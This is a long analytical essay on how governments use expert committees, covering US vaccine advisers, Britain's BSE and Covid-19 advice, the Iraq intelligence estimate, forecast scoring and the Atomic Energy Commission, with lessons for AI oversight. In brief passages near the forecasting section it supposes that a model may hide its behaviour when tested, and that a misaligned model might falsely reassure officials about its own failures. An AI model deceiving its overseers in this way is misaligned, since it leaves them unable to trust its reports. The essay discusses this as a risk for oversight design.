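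In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members and chose new ones. His department said the aim was to restore public trust in vaccines (HHS, 2025). The new committee voted to drop the universal recommendations for Covid-19 vaccines and for the hepatitis B vaccine at birth, and the CDC accepted both changes. In January 2026 the CDC also withdrew nearly half of its recommendations for childhood vaccines (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee and Changes to*, 2026), without asking even the new committee to vote on the change.

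The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On March 16, 2026, Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Massachusetts, found that Kennedy had broken a law requiring balanced advisory committees and had picked "distinctly unqualified" people. Murphy blocked 13 of the appointments, the new childhood schedule and every vote since the dismissals. The administration appealed only the block on the appointments. At a hearing on October 6, the chief judge of the appeals court complained that Murphy had not explained why blocking the appointees was justified (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*).

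The court order stopped the new committee without restoring the old one. By that hearing, the committee had not met since March and had cancelled two meetings. In *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), the government complained that no newly licensed vaccine for flu, Covid-19 or RSV (a common lung infection) could be added to the schedule while the committee could not act. The order also suspended some advice that had little to do with the dispute. One of the blocked votes had recommended a new RSV immunisation for infants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026* (2026).

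In April, the administration rewrote the committee's charter in ways that could bring in more opponents of vaccines, according to AP's *The Trump administration just updated rules for CDC's vaccine advisory panel* (2026). A judge can enforce a rule about balance, but here it took nine months, and the minister who lost the case still helped write the next set of rules.

Condorcet's arithmetic shows why this kind of replacement does so much damage. If a minister picks 13 people because they share an opinion, their 13 votes contain little more information than one, yet the result still looks like a committee's verdict. An AI panel could easily be replaced in the same way. The White House has already pushed out a director of the Commerce Department's testing centre after four days, and a panel whose votes could delay a valuable model would have more powerful enemies than that director had.

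Fixed, staggered terms would offer some protection if a minister could dismiss members early only for a stated reason, such as misconduct. If a quarter of the seats came up each year, a new minister would need three years to appoint a majority. The drawback is that these terms would also protect a panel that had grown complacent or too close to the industry. But a minister who thinks the panel is wrong can still publicly reject its advice and give reasons, without replacing its members.

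## British scientific committees in the BSE and Covid-19 crises

Ministers can also go wrong by relying too heavily on experts. British governments did so in two health crises a generation apart, BSE (bovine spongiform encephalopathy, or mad cow disease) and Covid-19. BSE is a fatal brain disease of cattle that proved able to kill people. In both crises, ministers asked respected scientists for advice before the science was settled, then told the public they were simply following that advice.

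### What the Southwood working party concluded

Government vets identified BSE in November 1986, and within about a year they had traced its spread to cattle feed made from the remains of other animals. In February 1988 officials at the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (MAFF) proposed destroying the sick cattle. Ministers hesitated, partly over the cost of compensating farmers, and that spring the government asked four scientists for advice. Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, chaired the group, and the other members were a virologist, a neurologist and a veterinary scientist. None of them was a leading researcher on the family of diseases that includes BSE. They recommended slaughter at their first meeting in June, but farmers could legally sell visibly sick cattle for food until slaughter became compulsory in August.

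The working party's full report came out in February 1989. The group based its reasoning on scrapie, a similar disease of sheep. People had eaten sheep with scrapie for more than two centuries without apparent harm, so if BSE was scrapie in a new host, it would probably be harmless to people too. The group called the risk to humans "remote" but added that if this assessment was wrong, the implications "would be extremely serious".

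The group advised manufacturers to keep cattle offal out of baby food, but gave no such advice about food for adults. This was hard to explain, because infected cattle that still looked healthy were entering the food supply, and their brains and spinal cords were the parts most likely to carry the disease. The group also expected 17,000 to 20,000 cases of BSE in total. Britain confirmed more than 180,000, about 37,000 of them in 1992.

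### From "remote" to "safe"

In November 1989 the government went further than Southwood and banned the riskiest offal from all human food. It presented the ban as an extra precaution that the science did not strictly require, so people applied it less carefully. In 1995 inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses passed as fit to eat.

In May 1990 a cat in Bristol died of a disease similar to BSE, which suggested that BSE could infect species that scrapie was not known to infect. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger on camera. The chief medical officer, Sir Donald Acheson, announced that everyone could eat beef safely.

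By then the government had a permanent panel, the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC). SEAC saw no need for new limits on human food after the cat's death, but it advised tighter rules when the evidence was more direct. In September 1990, after researchers had infected a pig in an experiment, it recommended keeping the banned offal out of all animal feed. In late 1995, after the failures in slaughterhouses, it advised against using cattle backbones to make mechanically recovered meat, the paste that machines strip from bones. That December the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, still said there was "no conceivable risk" of people catching BSE from cattle.

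On March 20, 1996, Dorrell told Parliament that ten people, all under 42, had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder. SEAC had concluded that the most likely cause was exposure to BSE before the 1989 offal ban. The new form has since killed 178 people in Britain.

SEAC recommended that meat from cattle older than 30 months be sold only off the bone, and the government accepted this. The measure did not reassure shoppers, supermarkets or the European Commission. Within two weeks ministers banned all meat from those cattle, more because confidence had been lost than because of any new finding by SEAC.

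### The Phillips Inquiry

Lord Phillips, a senior judge, led a public inquiry into these events and reported in October 2000. He found that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials believed the risk was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an overreaction. But for years they cited Southwood's opinion as if it were fact and overlooked the warning attached to it. Phillips called the campaign of reassurance a mistake, because in March 1996 people felt betrayed.

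The Phillips inquiry traced some of the harm to secrecy. In the first half of 1987, the agriculture ministry (MAFF) restricted what its own vets could learn about BSE, which slowed the reporting of cases. Later the government took precautions against a risk to humans, but did not clearly tell slaughterhouse workers and inspectors that human lives might depend on these measures.

MAFF was responsible both for promoting farming and for protecting people who ate its products, much as the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Many critics blamed this conflict of interest for the disaster, but Phillips found that MAFF had not followed a policy of favouring farmers over consumers. Even so, the arrangement made MAFF's reassurances hard to believe. The government created a separate Food Standards Agency in 2000 and abolished MAFF the next year.

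Phillips also criticised ministers for asking committees to settle questions that were not purely scientific. The 1988 decision on whether to destroy sick cattle depended on money and on how much risk was tolerable, and the government could have made it sooner without waiting for Southwood's working party. When the working party reported, officials failed to review its reasoning properly. They should have asked why offal was unsuitable for babies but acceptable for adults. Phillips wanted committees to explain the options and the uncertainty, and departments to keep enough in-house expertise to question the advice.

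### How SAGE worked

Twenty years later, Britain's main source of scientific advice on Covid-19 was the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Sir Christopher Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, co-chaired it. Baroness Hallett, a former judge, chairs the public inquiry into the pandemic. In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, Hallett (2025) reports that SAGE was designed for short emergencies but met 105 times in two years, with contributions from more than 350 scientists.

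Vallance and Whitty quickly brought together specialists in medicine, epidemiology, virology and behavioural science, but had no systematic way to check which fields were missing. According to the Inquiry's summary, reposted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), participants came through existing networks and had to be able to take time off from their jobs. People from government departments could attend as observers but speak only to ask a question or clarify a point.

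SAGE gave ministers a single consensus view, which Vallance and Whitty usually delivered. Both told the Inquiry that they agreed the vast majority of the time and could explain any differences. A single view is easier to act on than competing ones, but it can hide how divided the scientists were. Vallance also said that between March and May 2020 it was unclear how scientific advice reached the new ministerial groups running much of the response.

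### What it advised in early 2020

SAGE's minutes show how its view changed in the weeks before the first lockdown:

| Date in 2020 | What SAGE recorded | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | In a reasonable worst case, 80% of people catch the virus and 1% of those die | Published a plan on March 3 to contain and then delay the virus |
| March 10 | Britain probably has 5,000 to 10,000 cases and is four to five weeks behind Italy | Asked people with symptoms, on March 12, to stay at home for a week |
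| March 13 | The epidemic may be further ahead than expected, because the data are 5 to 7 days old | No new national restrictions until March 16 |
| March 16 | More social distancing is needed as soon as possible | Advised people to avoid pubs and unnecessary contact |
| March 23 | The virus is spreading faster than earlier estimates | Ordered a lockdown |

The worst case in the first row implied more than 500,000 deaths in a population of 67 million. SAGE had therefore recognised how bad the epidemic could be almost a month before the lockdown. But it badly overestimated how much time was left. Britain was only about two weeks behind Italy.

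Much of that error came from the estimate of how many days the epidemic took to double in size. Until mid-March, SAGE's modellers used a figure of about five days or more, but the true figure was nearer three. Over two weeks, an epidemic that doubles every five days grows about 7-fold (2^(14/5)), while one that doubles every three days grows about 25-fold (2^(14/3)).

Another assumption, which came from plans for influenza, was that Britain could slow the epidemic but not stop it. Serjeants' Inn's *The Covid Inquiry has published its first in a series of reports* (2024) summarises Hallett's finding that the country had prepared only for influenza and so for "the wrong pandemic". On March 13, SAGE unanimously agreed that completely suppressing the virus would lead to a second peak later. China did have an enormous wave when it dropped its controls in December 2022, but vaccines were available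 by then, so the prediction of a second peak was a weak reason not to delay infections.

Officials also worried that people would tire of restrictions if they started too early. Members of SAGE's behavioural group later denied that this idea, known as "behavioural fatigue", had come from them, and hundreds of behavioural scientists publicly asked to see the evidence. According to Hallett, the Cabinet Office and Downing Street had their own behavioural teams, so the advice was sometimes fragmented and it was unclear who was accountable for it.

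### "Following the science"

Ministers said throughout the spring that they were following the science. Whitty told the Inquiry that the phrase had at first seemed a welcome compliment but became "a millstone round our necks". Science could help estimate how many people would die under each set of restrictions, but it could not determine how much lost schooling was worth accepting to prevent those deaths. Economics was outside SAGE's remit.

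The slogan protected ministers, who could say an unpopular choice was the scientists', and exposed the scientists to abuse for decisions they had not made. It may also have discouraged ministers from asking questions. A minister who publicly accepts that the decision is theirs has a reason to ask how sure the advisers are about the doubling time.

The difference became clear that autumn. On September 21, SAGE recommended considering several immediate measures, including a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, chose milder restrictions, then ordered a second national lockdown from November 5. The choice of milder restrictions was plainly his. The public learned that the government had departed from the advice three weeks after the meeting, when SAGE published its minutes.

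In Northern Ireland, the chief medical officer, Sir Michael McBride, advised ministers while also holding policy and operational responsibilities in the Department of Health. He told the Inquiry that this was almost like wearing two hats. Hallett recommended making the post purely advisory because she found it difficult to see how McBride's advice could be free of the department's interests.

### What the Covid-19 Inquiry found

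Hallett's first report, in July 2024, covered preparations before 2020. It found groupthink, which NHS Providers (2024) describe as the tendency of people in a group to think about the same things in the same way. Ministers received too narrow a range of scientific advice and often failed to challenge it, while advisers lacked the freedom to express different opinions. Hallett called this a "systemic flaw" affecting officials, experts and ministers, according to Civil Service World, but put most of the blame on the people who ran the organisations responsible for preparedness.

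The second report, in November 2025, covered the decisions themselves. All four UK governments failed to appreciate the scale of the threat in early 2020 (Dunton, *Covid Inquiry*, 2025). The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) describes the response as often "too little, too late". Hallett concluded that the lockdowns undoubtedly saved lives but became inevitable only because of what governments had done and failed to do.

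The inquiry's most widely quoted finding was that locking down a week earlier, on March 16, would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000 (Tanner, 2025, *Government failures in early pandemic response cost 23,000 lives, inquiry finds*). This matches a 2021 study by modellers at Imperial College London, who estimated that an earlier lockdown would have cut deaths from 48,600 to 25,600. Their plausible range for the lower number was 15,900 to 38,400, so an earlier lockdown could have saved between about 10,000 and 33,000 lives.

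An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) accused the Inquiry of ignoring peer-reviewed research on how lockdowns affect mortality and of reaching a predetermined conclusion. A more specific objection is that many people had already begun to stay at home. Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, worked backwards from the dates of deaths and argued that infections were probably falling before the lockdown began. If so, the legal order contributed less than the Imperial model implies. Some of the people saved in the spring might also have died in a later wave.

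These objections cast more doubt on the exact number than on the case for acting earlier. Infections were doubling about every three days, so a week's delay in whatever slowed the epidemic, voluntary or compulsory, would make it about five times as large. But on March 16 SAGE was asking for more distancing, not yet for a full lockdown. Part of the delay therefore came from the scientists' own misjudgement of the timing, and the estimate does not measure the harm done by ignoring SAGE.

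### Did the committees judge reasonably?

Defenders say that both committees did their best with the evidence available. The Government Office for Science, which supports SAGE, told the Inquiry that the advisory structure was "sound and effective" (GO-Science, 2024). Hallett also praised the quality and speed of the scientists' advice. A bad outcome does not prove that the judgement was bad, since a disaster correctly estimated to have a 1% chance of happening will still happen about one time in a hundred.

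This defence works fairly well for Southwood's estimate, because scrapie was the best comparison available in 1989. It works less well for the precautions, because even a small chance of disaster can justify considerable expense. If the group had thought, to use invented numbers, that BSE had a 1% chance of being able to infect people and would kill 10,000 if it could, the expected loss would have been 100 lives. That is easily enough to justify keeping brains and spinal cords out of human food. The government itself reached that conclusion within months, so the necessary evidence was already available.

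The defence of SAGE is weakest on timing. Its members knew in early March that their data were about a week old and that testing missed most cases. Italy's daily death counts were public. A reasonable group could have misjudged the lag, but it could also have worked out the consequences of a three-day doubling time and told ministers how little time they might have.

### Procedures that could have helped

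Publishing the minutes promptly would have had few drawbacks. If SAGE had published its estimate that Britain was four to five weeks behind Italy, anyone with the two countries' death counts could have challenged it within days. SAGE's advice became public only from May 29, 2020, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2026). Hallett recommended that governments routinely publish expert advice at the earliest opportunity in a future emergency, with exceptions such as national security. In its guidance, the government promises publication "as and when appropriate" because it wants ministers to be able to consider public opinion and the harm that novel advice might cause. Some secrecy may be justified, but fear of the public's reaction led MAFF to play down BSE.

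Hallett's first report recommended greater use of red teams, groups of outsiders assigned to challenge a plan or its assumptions. A red team in February 2020 could have asked why Britain could not do what South Korea was doing. Such critics need real influence over decisions, because a committee soon learns to ignore a member who objects only when assigned to. Requiring the chair to answer their strongest objection in writing would help. It would also help to collect members' views separately before a discussion, much as the FDA's advisers all vote at the same time.

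Stated probabilities would have made it harder to turn "remote" into "safe". One reader may take "remote" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million. Experts also have to revise a number when the evidence changes. If SEAC had started from a 1% chance that BSE could infect humans, and had thought the cat's death ten times as likely if it could as if it could not, the chance would have risen to about 9%. Ministers would then have found it difficult to keep describing the risk in the same words. These figures are again invented, and experts with little data may give numbers that sound more precise than they are. The words "highly uncertain" in AISI's letter to Burnham could also lose their meaning as officials repeat them.

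A wider range of disciplines would have helped SAGE most in assessing how restrictions affected schools, care homes and people living alone. Hallett recommended a register of experts, refreshed through open calls for applicants. The Cabinet Office replied that a register already exists and that it would improve the selection process during 2026. It treated open calls as a longer-term ambition because of the work involved in assessing applications. Adding members slows meetings, and people from different fields can still share an assumption if they all start from the same influenza plan.

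Scientific advice helps only if someone in government can understand it. Vallance told the Inquiry that the officials who receive it need enough knowledge of science and data to "absorb the evidence and understand the implications". Ministers on Burnham's new Cabinet committee will need staff who can do the same with AISI's test results.

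## Intelligence estimates and the measured accuracy of analysts

SAGE's single consensus view could hide how far its scientists disagreed. US intelligence agencies also negotiate a single text for each of their National Intelligence Estimates, which contain their most important judgements, but an agency that disagrees can include its dissent. The main conclusion of the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons was wrong, even though the estimate included a correct dissent from the government's own nuclear specialists.

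### How the agencies agree on a text

A senior official, a senior military officer or the chair of a congressional committee can request an estimate, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*. An officer of the National Intelligence Council, which works for all the agencies, then sets out the questions and picks a lead author. The agencies comment on the draft, and their representatives meet to negotiate the wording. An agency that cannot accept a point may write a dissent.

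The heads of the agencies review the estimate. As the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2010) explains, its conclusions become the official position of the director of national intelligence, a post created after the Iraq estimate. The law requires an estimate to include other views "whenever the Council considers appropriate".

All this normally takes several months. Senator Richard Durbin asked for the Iraq estimate on September 9, 2002, and wanted it within three weeks. The agencies held one long meeting instead of several. A joint committee of nuclear specialists, which might have examined the main technical dispute, tried several times to meet but could not. The estimate was 90 pages long, almost twice the average, which encouraged busy readers to stop at the summary.

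### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes, and they obtained samples from a shipment seized abroad. The tubes might have been rotors for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas very fast to concentrate the form of uranium used in bombs, or bodies for small artillery rockets.

The CIA thought Iraq wanted the aluminium tubes for centrifuges. The Energy Department, which employed the government's centrifuge specialists, thought they were poorly suited to that use and that Iraq wanted them for its 81-millimetre rockets. The army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the recognised authority on conventional weapons, said the tubes would make poor rockets, which increased the CIA's confidence.

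A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, later went through the evidence. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) gives these details:

| Feature of the tubes | Argument for centrifuges | What counted against it |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy | It suggested a nuclear use | Fourteen countries had made rockets from it, and Iraq had declared in 1996 that it did too |
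| Thickness | The walls were too thick for rockets | Iraq's existing rockets had exactly the same dimensions |
| Precision | Rockets did not need it | It did not fit centrifuges well either, and inexperienced engineers often ask for too much precision when copying a design |
| Price | Paying up to $17.50 each showed high priority | An American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for less precise tubes |

Everyone agreed that the tubes could be used to enrich uranium, but a centrifuge built with them would have had only a fifth to a quarter of the capacity of Iraq's prototype from before the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of these centrifuges to make one bomb a year.

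Iraq had probably copied its rocket from an Italian one, the Medusa. A CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's exact specifications, an easy way to check the agency's view that the tubes were for centrifuges. The agency refused in early September 2002 because it had already reached that conclusion.

Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, which analysts also dismissed as a cover story. Iraq would have said this whether or not it was true, so the statement should hardly have changed anyone's mind. But some analysts counted it as further evidence of a nuclear programme, which meant that nothing Iraq said could have counted as evidence against one.

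The estimate judged with "moderate confidence" that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. Most agencies called the tubes "compelling evidence" of this. One was the NSA, which had no special knowledge of centrifuges or rockets and now sets the threshold for classified AI reviews. The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented about the tubes, but only the State Department's bureau dissented from the conclusion about the programme. After the invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and that rockets best explained the tubes.

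### Why the specialists lost

The commission's main explanation was that analysts fitted the evidence to an assumption. After the Gulf War they had discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was far more advanced than they had thought, and they did not want to be fooled again. Even the Energy Department, which rejected the tubes as evidence, shared the assumption that Iraq had restarted the programme, partly because of reports about uranium from Niger that turned out to rest on forged documents. Analysts argued fiercely about the tubes but came close to groupthink on the main question.

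The procedure made this worse by giving every agency an equal vote. A senior intelligence official complained to the commission that the FBI had the same vote as the Energy Department on a question about centrifuges. Readers could not tell from the phrase "most agencies believe" that the minority knew the most. The estimate also counted agencies as agreeing that the programme had restarted, even though each side rejected or discounted the evidence the other relied on. The CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency would not have reached that conclusion without the evidence of the tubes, while the Energy Department reached it without using that evidence. The Institute for Science and International Security (2003) had already complained that the process let weak evidence dominate strong evidence.

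The commission found no sign that the agencies had distorted the evidence for political reasons. But the Energy Department's analyst at the negotiations told it that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq had not restarted its programme, though the analyst denied that anyone had applied pressure. Experts may hold back an unwelcome view without being told to, and an inquiry looking for improper orders would miss this. Senior members of the administration played down the dissents in public, according to the Arms Control Association's *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES*.

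Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* calls the Energy Department the "only consistent bright spot" in the affair. The praise is fair for its work on the tubes but generous for the rest. The majority could not simply have deferred to specialists, because the army's rocket analysts were specialists too. Their two main experts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rockets, although the Energy Department had published them in August 2001. Readers needed to know what each agency had checked, and its official field of expertise was a poor guide to that. If several agencies one day vote on whether a frontier model is aligned, their summary should state which of them examined the training records and which only read the developer's report.

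### Scoring many forecasts

Friedman and Zeckhauser point out in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that US agencies do not systematically score their estimates, so nobody can tell whether critics are generalising from a few famous failures. Scoring requires a stated probability and a clear outcome, but American analysts often express likelihood in phrases rather than numbers, as Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues note in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*.

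The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. If an analyst gives five events an 80% chance each and four of them happen, the score is (4 × 0.2² + 0.8²) ÷ 5 = 0.16. Saying 100% each time would have given 0.20, and saying 50% would have given 0.25, so both overconfidence and excessive caution worsen the score. Some researchers add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure, so scores from different studies are not always comparable.

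Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, applied the method to 1,514 forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts' internal drafts attached numbers to their predictions, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Outside experts judged whether the predicted events had happened.

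The analysts did very well. In 94% of cases, the outcome they considered more likely occurred. Their Brier score, a measure of forecast error, was 0.074, while giving every event the same average probability would have scored 0.24. Senior analysts did better than junior ones. The analysts were also well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities were close to how often the events happened. Most of the calibration error came from too much caution. The stated probabilities typically differed from the true frequencies by about 13 percentage points. Moving them towards the extremes, so that 75% became 90% and 10% became zero, reduced the gap to about 5 points.

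Such a correction may suit routine political forecasts, but it would be reckless for forecasts of catastrophes, because it would turn a 10% chance of disaster into 0%. Mandel and Barnes advise other agencies to study their own records before adopting it.

The sample left out vague forecasts. About 16% of the predictions had no number because the analyst had written something like "could" or "might", and about 20% of the rest had no clear outcome. When Mandel and Barnes counted each vague prediction as a 50% forecast, the score rose only to 0.097. A greater worry is that the analysts might have chosen easy topics. Their larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found no support for this, because the most prominent judgements in the reports were as accurate as the others. Both studies cover Canadian analysts, who may not be typical.

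### Did outsiders beat analysts with secrets?

From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence community ran a forecasting tournament between university teams. The Good Judgment Project at the University of Pennsylvania won. It recruited thousands of volunteers, who gave probabilities for political and economic events and could revise them until each question closed. Some worked alone, some in teams, and some in a prediction market, where people trade on outcomes and the price serves as a forecast. Some also received training in probability. The researchers could then compare these methods.

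In *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), Tetlock and colleagues examined more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants on 199 events over two years. Individual skill was surprisingly consistent. Intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness predicted accuracy, and training and teamwork improved it. Teams did about 10% better than people working alone, according to Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds*. Each year the project put the best 2% of participants into elite teams and called them superforecasters. They stayed ahead in later years, so their success cannot have been due to luck alone.

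The project became famous for a stronger claim, reported by the Washington Times (2014), that its best forecasters were 30% more accurate than people with classified information. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* explains that "30% better" in these comparisons means a Brier score 30% lower.

technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, traced the claim to a study by Goldstein and colleagues. That study compared several ways of combining the volunteers' forecasts with a prediction market in which intelligence analysts traded:

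| How the project combined its forecasts | Result against the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| Best statistical method | About 35% lower Brier score (0.15 against 0.23) |
| Prediction market | About the same |
| Simple average | Notably worse |

The best method gave more weight to volunteers with good records and then pushed the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%. The researchers picked this method after seeing the results, though several others did nearly as well. It used forecasts from ordinary volunteers as well as superforecasters, and the study had no group made up only of superforecasters. Some analysts may have been trading outside their fields, such as a specialist on the Horn of Africa betting on the rouble. The study is good evidence that a government should combine forecasts carefully, but it does not show that amateurs know more than analysts who can read secret reports.

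It is also unclear whether the analysts' market was more accurate than their written reports. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) asked experienced analysts to read 41 reports and infer probabilities for 99 events. In a reply, *Too soon to tell*, David Mandel pointed out that these readers' own forecasts were as accurate as the market's and closely tracked the probabilities they inferred from the reports. The inferred probabilities may therefore reflect the readers' own views as much as the reports' contents.

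The agencies have struggled to use crowd forecasts. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) found that after sponsoring crowd forecasting for a decade, the agencies still did not regularly include it in intelligence reports.

### AI forecasters in 2026

In September 2026, AI systems took first and second place in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before. A year earlier, Metaculus's own bot, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, came 37th of 551, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. The improvement changed the mind of at least one sceptic, de Neufville (2026), who wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI forecasters were now close to human performance. He works with a company that builds them, but the leaderboard supports his claim.

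In a separate Metaculus comparison, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In spring 2025, the gap was about 20 points. The four best individual forecasters were still human. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points, so adding weak forecasters to a strong team made it worse.

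The Forecasting Research Institute reports that AI models have probably caught up with superforecasters on another test, ForecastBench (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Some ForecastBench questions include a current market price, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that no human or AI forecaster had clearly beaten that price. A model could therefore score well on those questions mostly by copying the market. Governments would have no such price to copy for questions about an unreleased AI model.

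### What scoring could do for judgements about AI

Government testers could score their own judgements about AI models. Before a release, they would state probabilities for events that someone else can check within months, such as whether outsiders will find a universal jailbreak in the first month, or whether an open-weight model will match this one's hacking score within half a year. If the testers gave 100 unrelated events a 90% chance each and were well calibrated, about 84 to 96 of them would happen. If only 70 did, ministers would know to discount the testers' confidence. Someone else should write the questions, because the testers could pick easy ones.

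Scoring can also help with a single dispute if the two sides break it into smaller questions. The CIA and the Energy Department could each have predicted how closely the Medusa's specifications would match the tubes, then looked up the specifications. Experts who disagree about whether a model is hiding its behaviour could predict how much its results will change when researchers remove signs that it is being tested.

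Knowledge of machine learning would probably matter for such questions. technicalities and colleagues suspect that expertise helps more in predicting what new models can do than in predicting politics, though they are only 40% confident. AI forecasters could supply many more predictions for little money, but officials should be wary of asking a model about its own failures or its successor's, because a misaligned model might give false reassurance.

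Officials most need to know how much the risk of a serious accident will rise if a company releases a particular model. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions like this one among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters. Answers to them are hard to score, whoever gives them, because nobody sees what would have happened if the decision had gone the other way, as with the drugs that the FDA rejected.

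A forecaster's record on rare disasters accumulates too slowly to be useful. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 each year and another puts it at 1 in 100. If ten years pass without one, their Brier scores will be 0.000001 and 0.0001, both almost perfect. The first forecaster's estimate implies a 99% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and the second's implies a 90% chance. An official who initially trusted them equally should now favour the first by only 52% to 48%, although their estimates of the annual risk differ tenfold.

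## The US Atomic Energy Commission and the government monopoly on nuclear technology

The Energy Department's centrifuge specialists, who were right about Iraq's aluminium tubes, worked in laboratories that the department had inherited from the US Atomic Energy Commission. From 1947 to 1975 the commission made America's nuclear weapons, owned the laboratories and paid most of the country's nuclear experts. During that time it also began to license private nuclear power stations. One organisation therefore had both the expertise and the authority, as would the single AI project that some people now propose.

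### What the 1946 Act set up

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the commission the owner of all material that could fuel a bomb and of every plant that could make enough of it to build one. The act also banned patents on inventions useful only for nuclear weapons.

The Act made nuclear information secret by default. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing their fuel, or using that fuel to generate power, except what the commission decided was safe to publish. The FBI had to investigate people before the commission let them see restricted data. Passing it on with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty if the jury recommended it.

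Congress put civilians in charge of nuclear technology. The president appointed the five commissioners with the Senate's consent and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Nine civilian scientists sat on a General Advisory Committee, serving staggered six-year terms and choosing their own chairman. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, handled every bill on the subject, and the commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed".

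On paper, these checks were better than most of those that protect expert advice today. But they all operated in secret, so other scientists, voters and most of Congress could not see whether they were working.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, earlier than most American officials had expected. The commission asked its advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms, while the Super would use the heat of an atomic bomb to fuse light ones. Adding more cheap fuel could increase its power almost without limit.

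Eight of the nine advisers met on October 29 and 30. Their chairman was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported that no member would endorse the proposal.

Some of the advisers' reasons for opposing the Super were technical. The bomb would need tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen that reactors would have to make, and only a full test could show whether the fuel would ignite. It was also unclear whether the Super would destroy a larger area per dollar than atomic bombs. Yet the advisers gave a determined effort a "better than even chance" of success within five years. Those odds were a reason to start work on a weapon that a rival might also build, so the technical doubts alone could not justify refusing to develop it.

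The moral objections went much further. Six members, including Oppenheimer, wrote that a super bomb "should never be produced" and might become a weapon of genocide. They thought America's atomic bombs were enough to answer a Soviet super bomb. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the president to invite other countries to renounce it too, since a test by a country that cheated would probably be detectable. None of the members was a pacifist, and they asked in the same report for faster work on battlefield atomic weapons.

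The advisers rightly separated their technical account, on which they all agreed, from their two statements of what the country should do. But even Oppenheimer later had trouble saying what the committee had opposed. In a cross-examination printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he said that the opposition had not been permanent. When asked whether the majority statement had opposed only a crash programme, he replied, "No. It opposed the program."

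### How Truman decided

The commissioners disagreed. In a memorandum of November 1949, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, they acknowledged that the commission could not settle the question. President Truman asked the secretaries of state and defence and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, to advise him. The military chiefs wanted the hydrogen bomb, as did the chairman of the Joint Committee and several prominent physicists, including Edward Teller.

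On January 31, 1950, the three officials met Truman for about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the weapon. When they said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice, and he announced the decision that day.

Truman had the authority to make the decision, but too few people took part in it. The advisers had asked the government to declassify enough information for a public statement of policy, but their own report stayed secret for about 25 years.

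The technical picture soon changed. Calculations in 1950 suggested that the existing design would need far more tritium than expected and would probably fail anyway. In early 1951 Teller and Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician, found a better one, in which radiation from an atomic bomb compresses a separate package of fusion fuel before it ignites. Oppenheimer found the idea "technically so sweet" that he dropped his opposition, though the moral objections applied to it just as much. The advisers' judgements can now be compared with events:

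| What the advisers wrote in 1949 | What happened |
|---|---|
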